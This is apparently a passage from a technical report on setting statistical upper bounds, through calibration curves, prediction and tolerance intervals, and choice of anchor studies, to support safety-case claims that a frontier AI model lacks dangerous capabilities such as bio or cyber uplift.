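Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. He assumes that, in a randomised trial, AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and that AI also helps with planning an attack. The six parameters in his model cover how many people there are of each type, how many have the skill, how many would be stopped, how many would try, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die.

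With these assumptions, the annual probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% (90% interval: 0.15% to 13%). Righetti values the additional expected deaths, about 12,000 a year, at roughly $100 billion, which meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

The trial result accounts for only part of this increase. Righetti also assumes that the share of other people with the skill rises from 0.1% to 1%, and that twice as many graduates per million would try. The number of capable people grows about elevenfold but the risk only about sevenfold, presumably because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try.

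In the wet-lab trial, an anchor study that Righetti co-authored, the AI group's success rate on the central tasks was 1.4 percentage points *lower* than the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. This is below the ten-point mark, but the comparison is loose because most participants were undergraduates, the tasks involved a harmless virus, and the models are now more than a year old.

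In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) apply the same approach to self-spreading malware that destroys data. They argue that the main obstacle is developing an "elite exploit", which breaks into widely used software without any action by the user. In their hypothetical anchor study, AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop one within three months. If an AI model with this effect were freely available without safeguards, expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1–10 billion a year.

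They ran their survey between July 2025 and January 2026. The median expert expected this capability in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. After Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Halstead and Righetti consider both dates too late. Expert judgements about AI can go out of date within months, but an anchor study remains a valid measurement of the model it tested.

### Asking about the outcome directly

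These methods break a harm into steps, estimate each step and multiply the estimates. Critics object that experts would give better answers if asked directly about the final outcome. An expert who answers directly can use everything known about a model, including its results on network ranges, while experts in the SaferAI pilot had to reason from one puzzle at a time. The steps may also leave out the most important effects. For example, attacks might become more common once they are profitable, and companies might spend more on defence as losses grow. Experts could then agree on every step and still reject the total.

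Errors in the steps also compound. The scenario in the SaferAI pilot includes three steps that each have a probability of success. If the two groups had disagreed about all three as they did about the four-hour puzzle, their estimates for the whole attack would have differed more than fivefold.

SaferAI replies that an explicit structure shows where experts disagree. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) add in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a numerical prediction is easier to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times the usual damage and no increase appears, its makers have to revise it. The pilot supports the first point, because a single question about annual damage would have produced a wide range of answers without showing that the experts disagreed about what the puzzles measure. Broad questions are also more open to interpretation. Even with the narrow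 question, participants wanted to know how strong the company's defences were and how long the attackers had.

In addition to using a step-by-step model, Halstead and Righetti asked 17 to 21 experts and superforecasters directly for the overall risk, and the answers implied that it would rise roughly three- to fivefold. Respondents broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed about individual parameters, such as how willing governments would be to release a worm. The totals alone would not have shown that disagreement. The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the respondents had already read an earlier version of the report, and the step-by-step model covers only the first major worm while the direct question covered a year's total damage.

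*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a larger survey, used only direct questions. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. This fivefold increase is close to the roughly sixfold increase that Righetti's 11 reviewers gave, from 0.1% to 0.6%, although the two surveys covered different events and the reviewers could see his estimates.

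An inability claim needs a much narrower forecast than any of these, because it concerns the result of one defined study of one model. Experts can forecast that result directly, without a chain of steps, and the developer can then measure their error against the actual result. A developer that collected such forecasts before every anchor study would have six errors after six studies, and could use them to set the standard deviation of the next expert prior.

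## Setting a conservative bound for the claim that a model is below the threshold

A calibration curve predicts a middle value, with or without borrowed information. If the line through the worked data set is right, about half of all models that score 7 would complete more than the predicted 75% of steps. To support an inability claim, evaluators need an upper limit that a model would seldom exceed, and that limit has to be below the harm threshold.

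### The formula, term by term

The one-sided upper prediction bound for a new model, in log-odds, is

bound = predicted value + *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + *d*²/*S*)

- The **predicted value** is the height of the line at the model's score, −1 + 0.3 × score.
- ***t*** sets the level. For a one-sided 95% bound from six anchors it is 2.132. With unlimited anchors it would be 1.645, and the difference is the price of estimating the scatter from so few points.
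- ***s*** is the residual standard deviation, 0.397.
- The **1** stands for the new model's own scatter.
- **1/*n*** is the uncertainty in the height of the line, with *n* = 6.
- ***d*²/*S*** is the uncertainty in its slope. Here *d* is the distance of the model's score from the anchors' average score (zero in this data set), and *S* is the sum of the anchors' squared distances from that average, which is 70.

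For the candidate at 2, the square root is √(1 + 0.167 + 0.057) = 1.106, and the bound is

−0.4 + 2.132 × 0.397 × 1.106 = 0.54

The upper bound is 63% of steps, below the 80% threshold, so the candidate passes. For the candidate at 7, the square root is 1.366 and the bound is 1.1 + 1.16 = 2.26 on the logit scale, or 90.5%. This candidate fails, although its predicted value of 75% is below the threshold.

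The bound is one-sided because only a result above it would make the claim false. Textbooks usually give the two-sided interval, as Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* does. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a 97.5% bound. For the candidate at 2, that bound would be 69%. Either version is defensible if the developer says which one it used.

According to Penn State, the formula is valid when the new score lies within the range of the data, the relation is a straight line, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Normality matters much more for a prediction interval than for a confidence interval, because a single new model's scatter doesn't average out. The candidate at 7 is outside the range of the data, so even 90.5% may be too low.

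Setting the bound equal to the threshold and solving for the score gives about 4.5, the highest score at which the six studies support the claim that a model is below the threshold. Using the fitted line alone would raise that cutoff to 7.95. Engineers call solving for the score this way inverse prediction, and NIST's handbook page *Single-Use Calibration Intervals* recommends solving such equations numerically.

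### One new model or many

The 4.5 bound is right for judging one model, but a developer that wants a standing rule, such as "models scoring below 4.5 need no anchor study", needs a different kind of bound.

Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo (2021), in *Coverage Intervals*, compare three kinds of interval using sixteen measurements of the iron content of an ore powder sold in bottles. The measurements averaged 67.10%. The 95% *confidence* interval for the average of all bottles runs from 66.85% to 67.35%. The 95% *prediction* interval for the one bottle a customer receives runs from 66.07% to 68.14%. The *tolerance* interval, meant to contain 90% of all bottles with 95% confidence, runs from 65.95% to 68.25%.

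For the worked data set, the one-sided tolerance bound should cover 95% of models with a given score, at 95% confidence.

| Upper bound | What stays below it | Candidate at 2 | Candidate at 7 | Highest score cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fitted line) | about half of models | 40% | 75% | 7.95 |
| 95% confidence | the average outcome at that score | 50% | 87% | 5.7 |
| 95% prediction | one new model | 63% | 90.5% | 4.5 |
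| 95%/95% tolerance | 95% of all models at that score | 78% | 96% | 2.3 |

A cut-off that will be used for many models needs the tolerance bound. The 95% of a prediction bound is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, each with six new anchor studies and one new model to test. A developer that reuses a cut-off has only one set of six studies, which may by chance give a bound that is too low. If the line and the normal scatter were exactly right and the six studies were repeated many times, the 95% prediction bound at a score of 2 would cover at least 95% of models in about 72% of the repetitions, but fewer than 78% of models in one repetition in twenty. A developer with one of those worst sets would keep clearing dangerous models more often than the 95% suggests, without knowing it.

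NIST attaches the same condition to its intervals, whose stated coverage applies when each set of calibration data is used for a single new observation. *Multiple Use One-sided Hypotheses Testing in Univariate Linear Calibration*, by Krishnamoorthy, Kulkarni and Mathew, treats the reuse of one calibration as a separate statistical problem.

The tolerance bound replaces *t* and the square root with a single multiplier of *s*, which software calculates from the non-central *t* distribution. At a score of 2, this multiplier is 4.24, compared with 2.36 for the prediction bound. The resulting cut-off also holds for models with lower scores, because outcomes rise with the score. If 95% of models scoring 2.3 stay below the threshold, more than 95% of models scoring 1 will too.

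If the developer knows in advance how many models it will clear, it can divide the allowed error among them. For ten models and a total error of 5%, each needs a 99.5% prediction bound, with *t* = 4.604, and the cut-off falls to 1.3. This limits the chance of even one mistake among the ten, so it is stricter than the tolerance bound, which allows a few models in a hundred to exceed the threshold.

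### Bounds that do not assume a bell curve

The multipliers above are valid only if the scatter is normal, and six points are too few to show that it is. *Conformal prediction* avoids this assumption by ranking residuals. The analyst supposes an outcome for the candidate, refits the line to all seven points and compares the seven residuals. If nothing but its score distinguishes the candidate from the anchored models, its residual has a one-in-seven chance of being the largest. The bound is the highest supposed outcome for which the candidate's residual is not the largest.

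This gives a bound of 51% for the candidate at 2 and 83% for the candidate at 7. These bounds hold with a probability of only 86% (six of seven possible ranks), which is the highest that six anchors can support. A developer that requires 95% gets a bound of 100% of steps for every candidate. With *n* anchors, ranking can support a probability of at most *n*/(*n* + 1), so 90% takes nine anchors, 95% takes nineteen and 99% takes ninety-nine.

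Stoudt and colleagues run into the same limit with the iron measurements. A two-sided interval from the smallest to the largest of the sixteen values has coverage of 15/17, or 88%, because a seventeenth value is equally likely to take any of seventeen ranks, and two of those fall outside the interval. Software set to 95% coverage still returned this interval and reported the actual coverage in a separate output.

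Simpler versions of the method do worse. *Split* conformal prediction fits the line to some anchors and ranks the residuals of the others. With three anchors for fitting and three for ranking, the highest possible level is 75%. A distribution-free tolerance bound needs far more data. For the largest of *n* outcomes to exceed the outcomes of 95% of models with 95% confidence, *n* has to be at least 59.

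The whole difference between 86% and 95% comes from the normal assumption, and readers of the claim should know that. Even without it, the bound depends on other assumptions. The one-in-seven chance assumes that the candidate is exchangeable with the anchored models, which is false for a developer's newest and strongest model.

### The same calculation in medicine

Drug researchers developed a version of this calculation for surrogate endpoints, which they had judged by a trial-level *R*² that is hard to interpret. *Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposed a number that doctors could use instead, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true outcome. An analyst finds it where the prediction limit around the regression line crosses "no effect". The cut-off is a minimum in medicine, where the benefit must be clear of zero, but a maximum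 for an inability claim, where the outcome must stay below the harm threshold.

Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, calculated this threshold from ten trials in early disease and ten in advanced disease. They measured effects by the *hazard ratio*, the rate of events with the treatment divided by the rate without it. In advanced disease, a treatment had to lower the hazard ratio for progression or death to 0.86 or less before they could predict a survival benefit. Leaving out one trial of only 150 patients reduced the correlation between the effects on progression or death and on survival from 0.99 to 0.74, and moved the threshold to a more demanding 0.77. The researchers found no defect in the trial that justified excluding it.

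The cut-off in the worked data set is just as sensitive. Leaving out one anchor at a time gives cut-offs from 3.75 to 6.6, and the highest comes from leaving out the strongest model, whose 72% was the most worrying result. Without that study, the remaining points lie closer to a flatter line, which lowers the bound and raises the cut-off. A cut-off of 6.6 would also be far beyond the strongest remaining anchor, at 3. The formula doesn't prevent this, so the developer has to state the restriction to the anchored range separately.

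Sometimes no cut-off exists. Lux, Böhme and colleagues (2019), in *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis for the predictive value*, studied sixteen trials of hormone treatments for metastatic breast cancer and found a threshold of 0.60. Among the six trials of first-line treatment it was 0.75. In the other ten, no effect on the surrogate was large enough to predict a survival benefit, even though the correlation was 0.71. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, found from eighteen trials that a drug had to lower systolic pressure by 7.1 mmHg more than the control to predict fewer strokes, but they could not estimate a threshold for deaths. In the worked data set, an analyst with only the three strongest anchors also has no cut-off, because with one degree of freedom *t* is 6.31 and the bound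 is above 80% at every score.

Lux and colleagues also describe when German assessors use the surrogate threshold effect. The assessors consider a surrogate valid if the lower confidence limit of its correlation is above 0.85, and they can draw no conclusion if the upper limit is below 0.7. They use the surrogate threshold effect for everything in between. The worked data set has a correlation of 0.95, but its confidence limits are 0.63 and 0.995, so it would fall in the middle group.

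A trial can clear the threshold of 0.60 without showing the survival benefit that the rule predicts. One of the sixteen breast cancer trials, which added the drug everolimus to standard treatment, had a hazard ratio for progression of 0.45, with an upper limit of 0.54. Its hazard ratio for death was 0.89, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.10, so it did not establish a survival benefit. Buyse and colleagues warn that the method assumes the relation found so far will hold for future drugs, which may work differently from those already tested. Similarly, the relation between benchmarks and anchor studies may not hold for AI models trained with new methods.

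### Adding the uncertainty that the formula leaves out

A Bayesian analyst gets the bound by simulation:

1. Draw an intercept, a slope and a scatter from the values that remain plausible given the anchor studies.
2. Draw a true capability score for the candidate from its own distribution.
3. Compute the line's value at that score and add a random residual of the drawn size.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the value that 95% of the results stay below.

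If the priors are flat (for the scatter, flat on its logarithm) and the score is exact, the Bayesian bound equals the classical prediction bound. Stoudt and colleagues obtained 66.08 to 68.13 for a single bottle with weak priors, almost the same as the classical interval. A Bayesian bound is more or less cautious than the classical one only when the analyst adds information, and with six anchors the prior for the scatter has the most influence. An analyst who is certain that the scatter is 0.40 can use 1.645 in place of 2.132, which raises the cut-off from 4.5 to 5.2. Six points don't justify that certainty, because they are compatible with a scatter two or three times as large.

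Step 2 brings in the noise in the candidate's score. If the anchored models' scores are equally noisy, the scatter around the line already contains this noise and the analyst shouldn't add it again. The addition matters when the candidate has taken fewer benchmarks. Suppose its score has an extra standard error of 1 point. With a slope of 0.3, that adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the variance under the square root:

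−0.4 + 2.132 × √(0.193 + 0.09) = 0.73

The bound for the candidate that scored 2 rises from 63% to 68%, and the cut-off falls from 4.5 to 4.0. Buyse and colleagues recommend a cruder rule for their trials, that the whole confidence interval of the surrogate effect should lie beyond the threshold. Here that would lower the cut-off of 4.5 by 1.645 points, to 2.9. Their rule is stricter because it assumes bad luck in both the score and the outcome at the same time.

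The simulation can also sample the shape of the curve, using the weights discussed earlier, and include the slope correction for noisy anchor scores. The shape hardly matters for the candidate at 2, whose bound is 64% when the line has a curvature term. With the same term, the cut-off falls to 4.0 and the candidate at 7 has a bound of 97%.

Removing sampling error from the scatter would lower the bound. Part of the scatter comes from the limited number of attempts in each anchor study, and harm depends on a model's real ability rather than its luck in one exercise. If sampling error accounts for 0.3 of the 0.40, the bound on the real ability of the candidate at 2 is about 57%. Reporting the bound on the measured outcome is simpler and safer, and someone can later check it by running the study.

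### What each mistake costs

The confidence level should depend on how bad it would be to clear a model that would have crossed the threshold, compared with refusing to clear a harmless one, which usually means paying for an anchor study or delaying a release. If a wrong clearance is *k* times as bad as a needless refusal, the developer should clear a model only when its chance of exceeding the threshold is below 1/(*k* + 1). Using a 95% bound, which statistics doesn't require, therefore treats a wrong clearance as 19 times as bad as a needless refusal.

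| Wrong clearance costs, relative to a needless refusal | Level of the bound | Highest score cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times as much | 80% | 6.3 |
| 9 times | 90% | 5.4 |
| 19 times | 95% | 4.5 |
| 99 times | 99% | 2.4 |
| 999 times | 99.9% | −2.8 |

The candidate at 7 has about a 31% chance of exceeding 80% of steps, so clearing it makes sense only if a wrong clearance is no more than about twice as bad as a needless refusal. The candidate at 2 has about a 0.8% chance, so clearing it makes sense as long as a wrong clearance is no more than about 130 times as bad.

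The real ratio could be much higher. Righetti estimated that AI assistance to novices that meets his ten-point mark would cause roughly $100 billion a year in expected harm. If we assume an anchor study costs $10 million, the ratio is 10,000 to 1, and no score would pass with six anchors. The calculation isn't informative at that ratio, because a 99.99% bound depends on the far tail of the distribution, and six anchors provide data only near the middle. When the expected harm is that large, a benchmark-based claim can't replace an anchor study or safeguards, however low the candidate scores.

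A very strict level also has a drawback that the table doesn't show. If the rule clears almost no models, developers will run the anchor study on every model or, more likely, ignore the rule.

The developer loses out when a model is needlessly refused clearance, but other people bear most of the harm when one is wrongly cleared. A regulator should therefore set the confidence level for the bound, or the developer should publish it, before anyone scores the candidate model.

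### Writing the bound into a safety case

British nuclear regulation introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which compares safety case practice in older industries and frontier AI. For AI, the 2024 report *Safety Cases* set out the inability argument in general terms. *Safety cases for frontier AI* sketched an inability argument that breaks the claim into a list of capability "red lines" the model must not cross, and Goemans and colleagues filled in a template for cyberattacks.

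The template has a place for everything a bound requires. It uses Claims Arguments Evidence, a notation that splits a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. The move from real attacks to puzzles is one kind of step, called a *substitution*. Each substitution carries a *side-claim*, the assumption that makes it valid. The template also records *defeaters*, reasons a claim might fail despite its evidence. A calibration curve is a quantitative substitution. The bound is evidence for the step from benchmark scores to the anchor outcome, and the formula's conditions are that step's side-claims.

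The case also depends on other steps, such as the one from the anchor study to real attacks, and each adds uncertainty. Murray and colleagues point out that high confidence in a top-level claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it. If a case rests on five independent claims, each at 95%, the probability that all five hold is only 77%. To reach 95% overall, each would need 99%. At 99% confidence, the bound for the candidate at 2 is 78%, so it would still narrowly pass.

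The wording of the claim matters as well. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates, and that developers of such benchmarks sometimes present these rates as probabilities of unsafe behaviour. They recommend terms like "observed frequency". The numbers in an inability claim need the same care, because "95%" can easily read as the probability that the model is safe. A claim for the candidate at 2 could read:

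> Without safeguards, this version of the model would complete fewer than 80% of the steps in the network exercise. Six models with capability scores from −5 to 5 have completed the exercise. Their results predict 40% for this model, which has a score of 2, with a one-sided 95% upper prediction bound of 63%. The 95% applies to one new model, and only if (1) evaluators elicited this model's capabilities as fully as those of the six, (2) the log-odds of completing a step rise in a straight line with the score, (3) the scatter around that line is normal and equally large at every score, and (4) this model departs from the line only for reasons that also affected the six. The bound does not cover later versions, other exercises or real attacks.

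The developer can then state how large an error would overturn the claim, which gives critics a specific number to dispute.

| Assumption | Error that would raise the bound to 80% |
|---|---|
| Equal elicitation | A gap of 2.5 points in the candidate's capability score |
| Size of the scatter | A standard deviation of 0.76 instead of 0.40 |
| No special advantage in the exercise | An offset of 0.85 in log-odds, for example from a developer whose models are unusually good at operating networks |

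These margins are generous if only one assumption fails, but smaller errors in all three could have the same effect. For example, an elicitation gap of 1 point, a scatter of 0.5 and an offset of 0.3 would together bring the bound to about 81%.

A safety case also has to stay current. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes it as a document that lasts from the start of development to decommissioning, and Goemans and colleagues ask for a written protocol for revising it when circumstances change. The developer needs to recalculate the bound after a new anchor study, a refit of the capability scale, an improvement to the scaffold or further fine-tuning of the model, and should publish the result even if the model no longer passes.

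No wording would justify the claim that the candidate at 7 is below the threshold. "Predicted to complete 75% of steps, below the threshold of 80%" would be accurate but misleading. The developer can report that the score lies outside the anchored range, that the bound is 90.5% even if the line continues to hold there, and that the six studies do not support an inability claim for this model.

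## Deciding which model gets the next expensive study

A developer whose candidate has failed can pay for another anchor study. *Optimal design* is the branch of statistics that works out in advance which experiment would most improve a given estimate. Here the estimate is the calibration curve's value at the score used for the decision, and the possible experiments are anchor studies of the available models.

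### One more study

For the candidate at 7, the variance of the fitted value is 1/6 + 49/70 = 0.87, in units of the residual variance. Adding a study of a model with score *x* reduces it by

(1/6 + 7*x*/70)² / (1 + 1/6 + *x*²/70)

The numerator is large when an error in the line at *x* tends to come with an error at 7. The denominator is the variance of the new result around the current line. The formula doesn't use any study's outcome, so the analyst can compare studies before paying for any of them. The table also gives the variance for a line with a curvature term.

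| Score of the next model studied | Variance at 7, straight line | Variance at 7, with curvature |
|---|---|---|
| No new study | 0.87 | 3.20 |
| 7 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 1.96 |
| 0 | 0.84 | 2.97 |
| −5 | 0.79 | 3.06 |

Of these options, studying a model at the decision score, 7, is best whether the relation is straight or may bend. A study at 5 reduces the uncertainty at 7 by 73% of what a study at 7 would if the relation is straight, but by only about half if it may bend. If the relation is straight, a study at about −1.7 would not reduce the uncertainty at 7, because errors in the line's height at those two scores are unrelated.

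The formula also absurdly ranks a model scoring 9 above one scoring 7, and the ranking keeps rising with score up to 49, because it is based on a relationship that stays linear at every score.

### When another model's study cannot help

The drop from 0.87 to 0.46 is in the variance of the fitted curve at 7. A second model at 7 would still scatter around that curve, so its prediction variance would fall only from 1.87 to 1.46, and its standard error by 11%. If the model tested at 7 is the candidate itself, the developer has a measurement and no longer needs the prediction.

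This candidate needs its own study, because no single study of another model, whatever that model's score or result, would bring the candidate's 95% bound under the 80% harm threshold. A low result for another model that scores 7, for example, would pull the line down but also raise the estimated scatter, and the candidate's bound would stay at or above 86% however low the result. Even if unlimited anchors confirmed the present line and scatter, the candidate would still have a 24% chance of exceeding the threshold.

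The candidate's own study would have to be large. If each attempt either passed or failed and the true pass rate was 75%, the developer would need about 175 attempts to expect a 95% upper limit below 80%.

A candidate at 5 narrowly fails at present, with a bound of 82%. If another model at 5 completed between 34% and 65% of the steps in the exercise, the bound would drop below 80%. On the current fit, the chance of this is 57%.

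### The value of information

*Bayesian Experimental Design* (Chaloner and Verdinelli, 1995) gives the general rule behind this comparison and traces it to the statistician Dennis Lindley. For each possible study, the analyst lists the possible results, works out the best decision after each one, and averages the consequences, weighting each result by its probability. The best study has the highest average. Its *value of information* is how much that average improves on the expected outcome of deciding now.

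Suppose a wrong clearance is 19 times as bad as a needless refusal, the ratio implied by a 95% bound. The candidate at 5 has a 7% chance of exceeding the threshold, so refusing it has an expected loss of 0.93 needless refusals. A study that measured the candidate's outcome exactly would eliminate that loss.

| Candidate's score | Decision now | Value of studying the candidate | Value of studying another model at that score |
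|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Clear | 0.14 | Close to 0 |
| 5 | Refuse | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| 7 | Refuse | 0.69 | 0 |

The values are in units of one needless refusal, before subtracting the cost of the study. Studying the candidate at 7 is worth less than studying the one at 5 because refusing the candidate at 7 is more often correct. Studying the second model is worth little for any single decision, but the developer can reuse the result. Across eight candidates near 5, it would be worth about as much as one candidate's own study. An extra anchor therefore makes most sense when the models it will help to judge don't exist yet, or when the developer has many minor versions to decide on.

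The variance a study would remove is easier to calculate than the study's value, and the two can disagree. A study at a benchmark score of 7 looks excellent by variance, but it is useless for deciding about the current candidate if it tests someone else's model. Chaloner and Verdinelli make the related point that a design suited to estimating a parameter may not suit prediction.

They also show that prior information matters most when there are few observations. If pooling with other domains had already fixed the slope exactly, the variance at 7 would be 1/6, and one more study would reduce it to 1/7 whatever the model's score. The developer could then pick the cheapest model to study. That choice depends on the prior being right, and they warn that a Bayesian design can take no observations on a quantity that the prior treats as well known. For a safety claim, an old anchor study from another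 domain is a poor reason to skip testing models that score near the decision threshold.

### Seven studies from scratch

A developer starting with no anchors, and no model stronger than 5, faces a different problem. Hoel and Levine solved it in 1964, and Bos, Levenberg and Ortega-Cerdà (2019), in *Optimal Polynomial Prediction Measures and Extremal Polynomial Growth*, restate the result. For a straight line, all the studies belong at the two ends of the available range. The line through average outcomes at −5 and 5 predicts, for a score of 7,

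1.2 × (outcome at 5) − 0.2 × (outcome at −5)

The number of studies at each end should be proportional to the size of that end's weight. The ratio is 6 to 1, so with seven studies, six should be at the top and one at the bottom. This rule assumes that the scatter is equal across the whole range.

Two scores are enough because of a theorem in *Spacing of Information in Polynomial Regression* (de la Garza, 1954). For a polynomial of degree *m*, any arrangement of studies can be matched in precision by one that uses only *m* + 1 distinct values. *On a Theorem of Hoel and Levine on Extrapolation Designs* (Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1965) extends the extrapolation result to some curves that aren't polynomials.

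Studies at only two benchmark scores can't show whether the relationship bends, because many curves pass through any two points. Moving some of the studies to a third score in the middle can reveal a bend, but it makes the estimate somewhat less precise if the relationship is a straight line.

| Seven studies | Variance at 7, straight line | Variance at 7, with curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced from −5 to 5 | 0.77 | 2.99 |
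| One at −5, six at 5 | 0.28 | Cannot be estimated |
| One at −5, one at 0, five at 5 | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One at −5, two at 0, four at 5 | 0.40 | 1.24 |

Moving one study from the top to the middle raises the standard error of the straight-line prediction by only 8%, but one middle study is a weak test for a bend. With a scatter of 0.40, its distance from the line between the two ends has a standard error of 0.45 in log-odds. The bend fitted to the worked data set would produce a gap of about 0.4 there. Chance could easily produce a gap that size, so the middle study would detect only a much larger bend.

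An extra level is still worth having. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), which studies how to choose training runs for scaling laws, reaches a similar position. Its law needs at least two levels to fit, and extra levels allow a test of the law's form and make the fit less sensitive to one odd run. A developer who expects to argue about models beyond the anchored range should probably accept the 1–2–4 split, since critics will mainly dispute the shape of the curve.

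Six different models that all score exactly 5 are unlikely to exist, but models scoring between about 4 and 5 would do nearly as well. They should come from several developers, since otherwise the six would provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent models.

### New models or more attempts

The developer could also spend the money repeating an old study. That reduces the anchor's measurement error, but not the error that comes from differences between the model studied and others with the same benchmark score.

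In the earlier split of the scatter, 0.09 of the total variance of 0.16 is error within each study and 0.07 is real variation between models. Repeating the study on the model at 5 lowers the variance of its result to 0.07 + 0.09/2 = 0.115, which lowers the variance at 7 from 0.87 to 0.72. Studying a new model at 5 instead would lower it to 0.58. Matching that with the old model would take nine studies' worth of attempts in total. A repeat would be as good as a new model if all the scatter were within-study error, and would not help if none of it were.

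The comparison changes when attempts are cheap and new models are expensive to set up. A standard result from survey sampling gives the best number of attempts per model:

attempts = √((set-up cost per model / cost per attempt) × (variance of one attempt / variance between models))

Near a success rate of 50%, one pass-or-fail attempt has a variance of about 4 in log-odds. If setting up a model costs as much as ten attempts, the formula gives √(10 × 4/0.07), or about 24 attempts per model. If set-up costs no more than one attempt, the formula gives about 8. So ten attempts, the usual number on AISI's network ranges, is reasonable when set-up is cheap but too few when engineers spend weeks on each model. In a human trial, the formula gives the number of participants instead of attempts.

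Extra attempts needn't be spread evenly across anchors. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) studied language models that give slightly different scores each time they judge the same answer, and found that repeating judgements where the scores varied most gave a smaller worst-case error than spreading them evenly. For anchors, an analyst should weigh the noise in each model's result by that result's influence on the prediction at 7. Noise alone would seem to favour the weakest models, because success rates near 0 or 100% are the noisiest in log-odds, but the weakest model's outcome has little influence on the prediction. The strongest anchor is therefore usually the best choice for extra attempts.

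Repeating an evaluation doesn't correct for what it leaves out. For example, running a network exercise without defenders many times doesn't show how a model would perform against defenders. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) considers a company that assigns models to tasks using imperfect scores. It finds that re-evaluation doesn't remove the error that comes from the score being only a proxy, and that this was the larger of its two sources of error on a real production log.

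### One study at a time

Studies usually happen in sequence, so the developer can recalculate after each result. The closest published method for AI comes from scaling laws, where the expensive experiments are training runs. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, rank each possible run by

(reduction in variance within each plausible fit + reduction in disagreement between fits) / costᵅ

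and measure both reductions in the region where the prediction matters. The second term rewards runs that would tell competing curves apart. In the worked data set, the straight and curved lines differ by about 0.6 in log-odds at a score of 7, and by only about 0.2 at 5, 0 and −5. A study at 7 therefore scores well on both terms.

The exponent α sets how heavily cost counts. For a straight-line fit with α = 1, a study at 5 beats one at 7 if it costs less than 73% as much. Li and colleagues use α = 0.4, which favours informative runs over cheap ones, so the study at 5 would have to cost less than 45% as much.

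They tested the method on 65 scaling-law problems. With about 10% of the budget, it often came close to the accuracy of a fit to all the data, and it did better than classical designs. But it chose from pools of 36 to 2,702 possible runs, and it starts with 2.5 of the cheapest runs per parameter. A straight line has two parameters, so the method would need five studies before it starts choosing. *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (2026) reports similar savings, using less than a tenth of the compute of grid search, but lists as a limitation that its method assumes the form of the law is known.

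Adaptive methods can go badly wrong when they assume an unsuitable statistical model. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) compared adaptive allocation with taking every test item in turn, using simulated calls to two language-model judges. The adaptive version needed 81–88% less budget with a suitable model. When the model was unsuitable, adaptive allocation concentrated on the items the model fit worst, and its 90% intervals contained the true value in only 13–23% of runs. A developer takes the same risk by assuming a straight-line relationship between benchmark scores and study results and choosing every study to estimate that line more precisely.

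A simple precaution is to reserve one study in every few for checking the curve, and to decide in advance what benchmark score the model in that study should have. Choosing later studies based on earlier results doesn't itself bias the slope, because the analyst has seen those results.

The developer can stop buying studies once the remaining uncertainty no longer affects the decision. Khosravi and Huo check whether the same assignment stays best across every table of scores consistent with the evidence, by solving the problem once at the estimated scores and once at the least favourable ones. Here, the candidate at 2 needs no more studies once it would be cleared under every plausible curve.

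### How often to buy the expensive test

A regulator may care less about one candidate than about the average outcome across many models. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived how often to pay for an accurate rating when a cheap one is available for everything:

rate = √((cheap cost / expensive cost) × error / (variance − error))

The error is the mean squared error of the cheap rating, and the variance is that of the expensive rating. Suppose running the benchmarks costs 1% as much as an anchor study. With the *R*² of 0.91 from the worked data set, the rule gives an anchor study to about one model in 32. With an *R*² of 0.25, it gives one to about one model in six.

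Their formula is for large numbers of rated items, and six models are too few to estimate the *R*² it needs. The second version is more useful here because it samples more often where the cheap rating is more likely to be wrong, in proportion to the square root of the expected squared error. For anchor studies, that suggests choosing models from a new developer or with a new training method, even when their scores are unremarkable.

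### Tests between a benchmark and a full study

Some tests, such as one section of a network range or a two-day laboratory practical, cost more than a benchmark and less than an anchor study. Kapoor and colleagues describe five levels of evaluation: single questions, chat benchmarks, agent benchmarks, agent benchmarks with log analysis, and open-world tests. An intermediate test is useful if it predicts the part of the anchor outcome that the capability score does not.

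Suppose a short exercise, run on all six anchored models and the candidate, cuts the residual scatter from 0.40 to 0.28. Estimating the exercise's weight uses one more degree of freedom, so *t* rises from 2.13 to 2.35. If the candidate with a score of 5 does as well on the exercise as that score suggests, its bound falls from 82% to 79% and it passes. The candidate with a score of 7 still fails, with a bound of 88%. The exercise is worthwhile only if all the anchored models take it too, which may mean running models the developer has retired.

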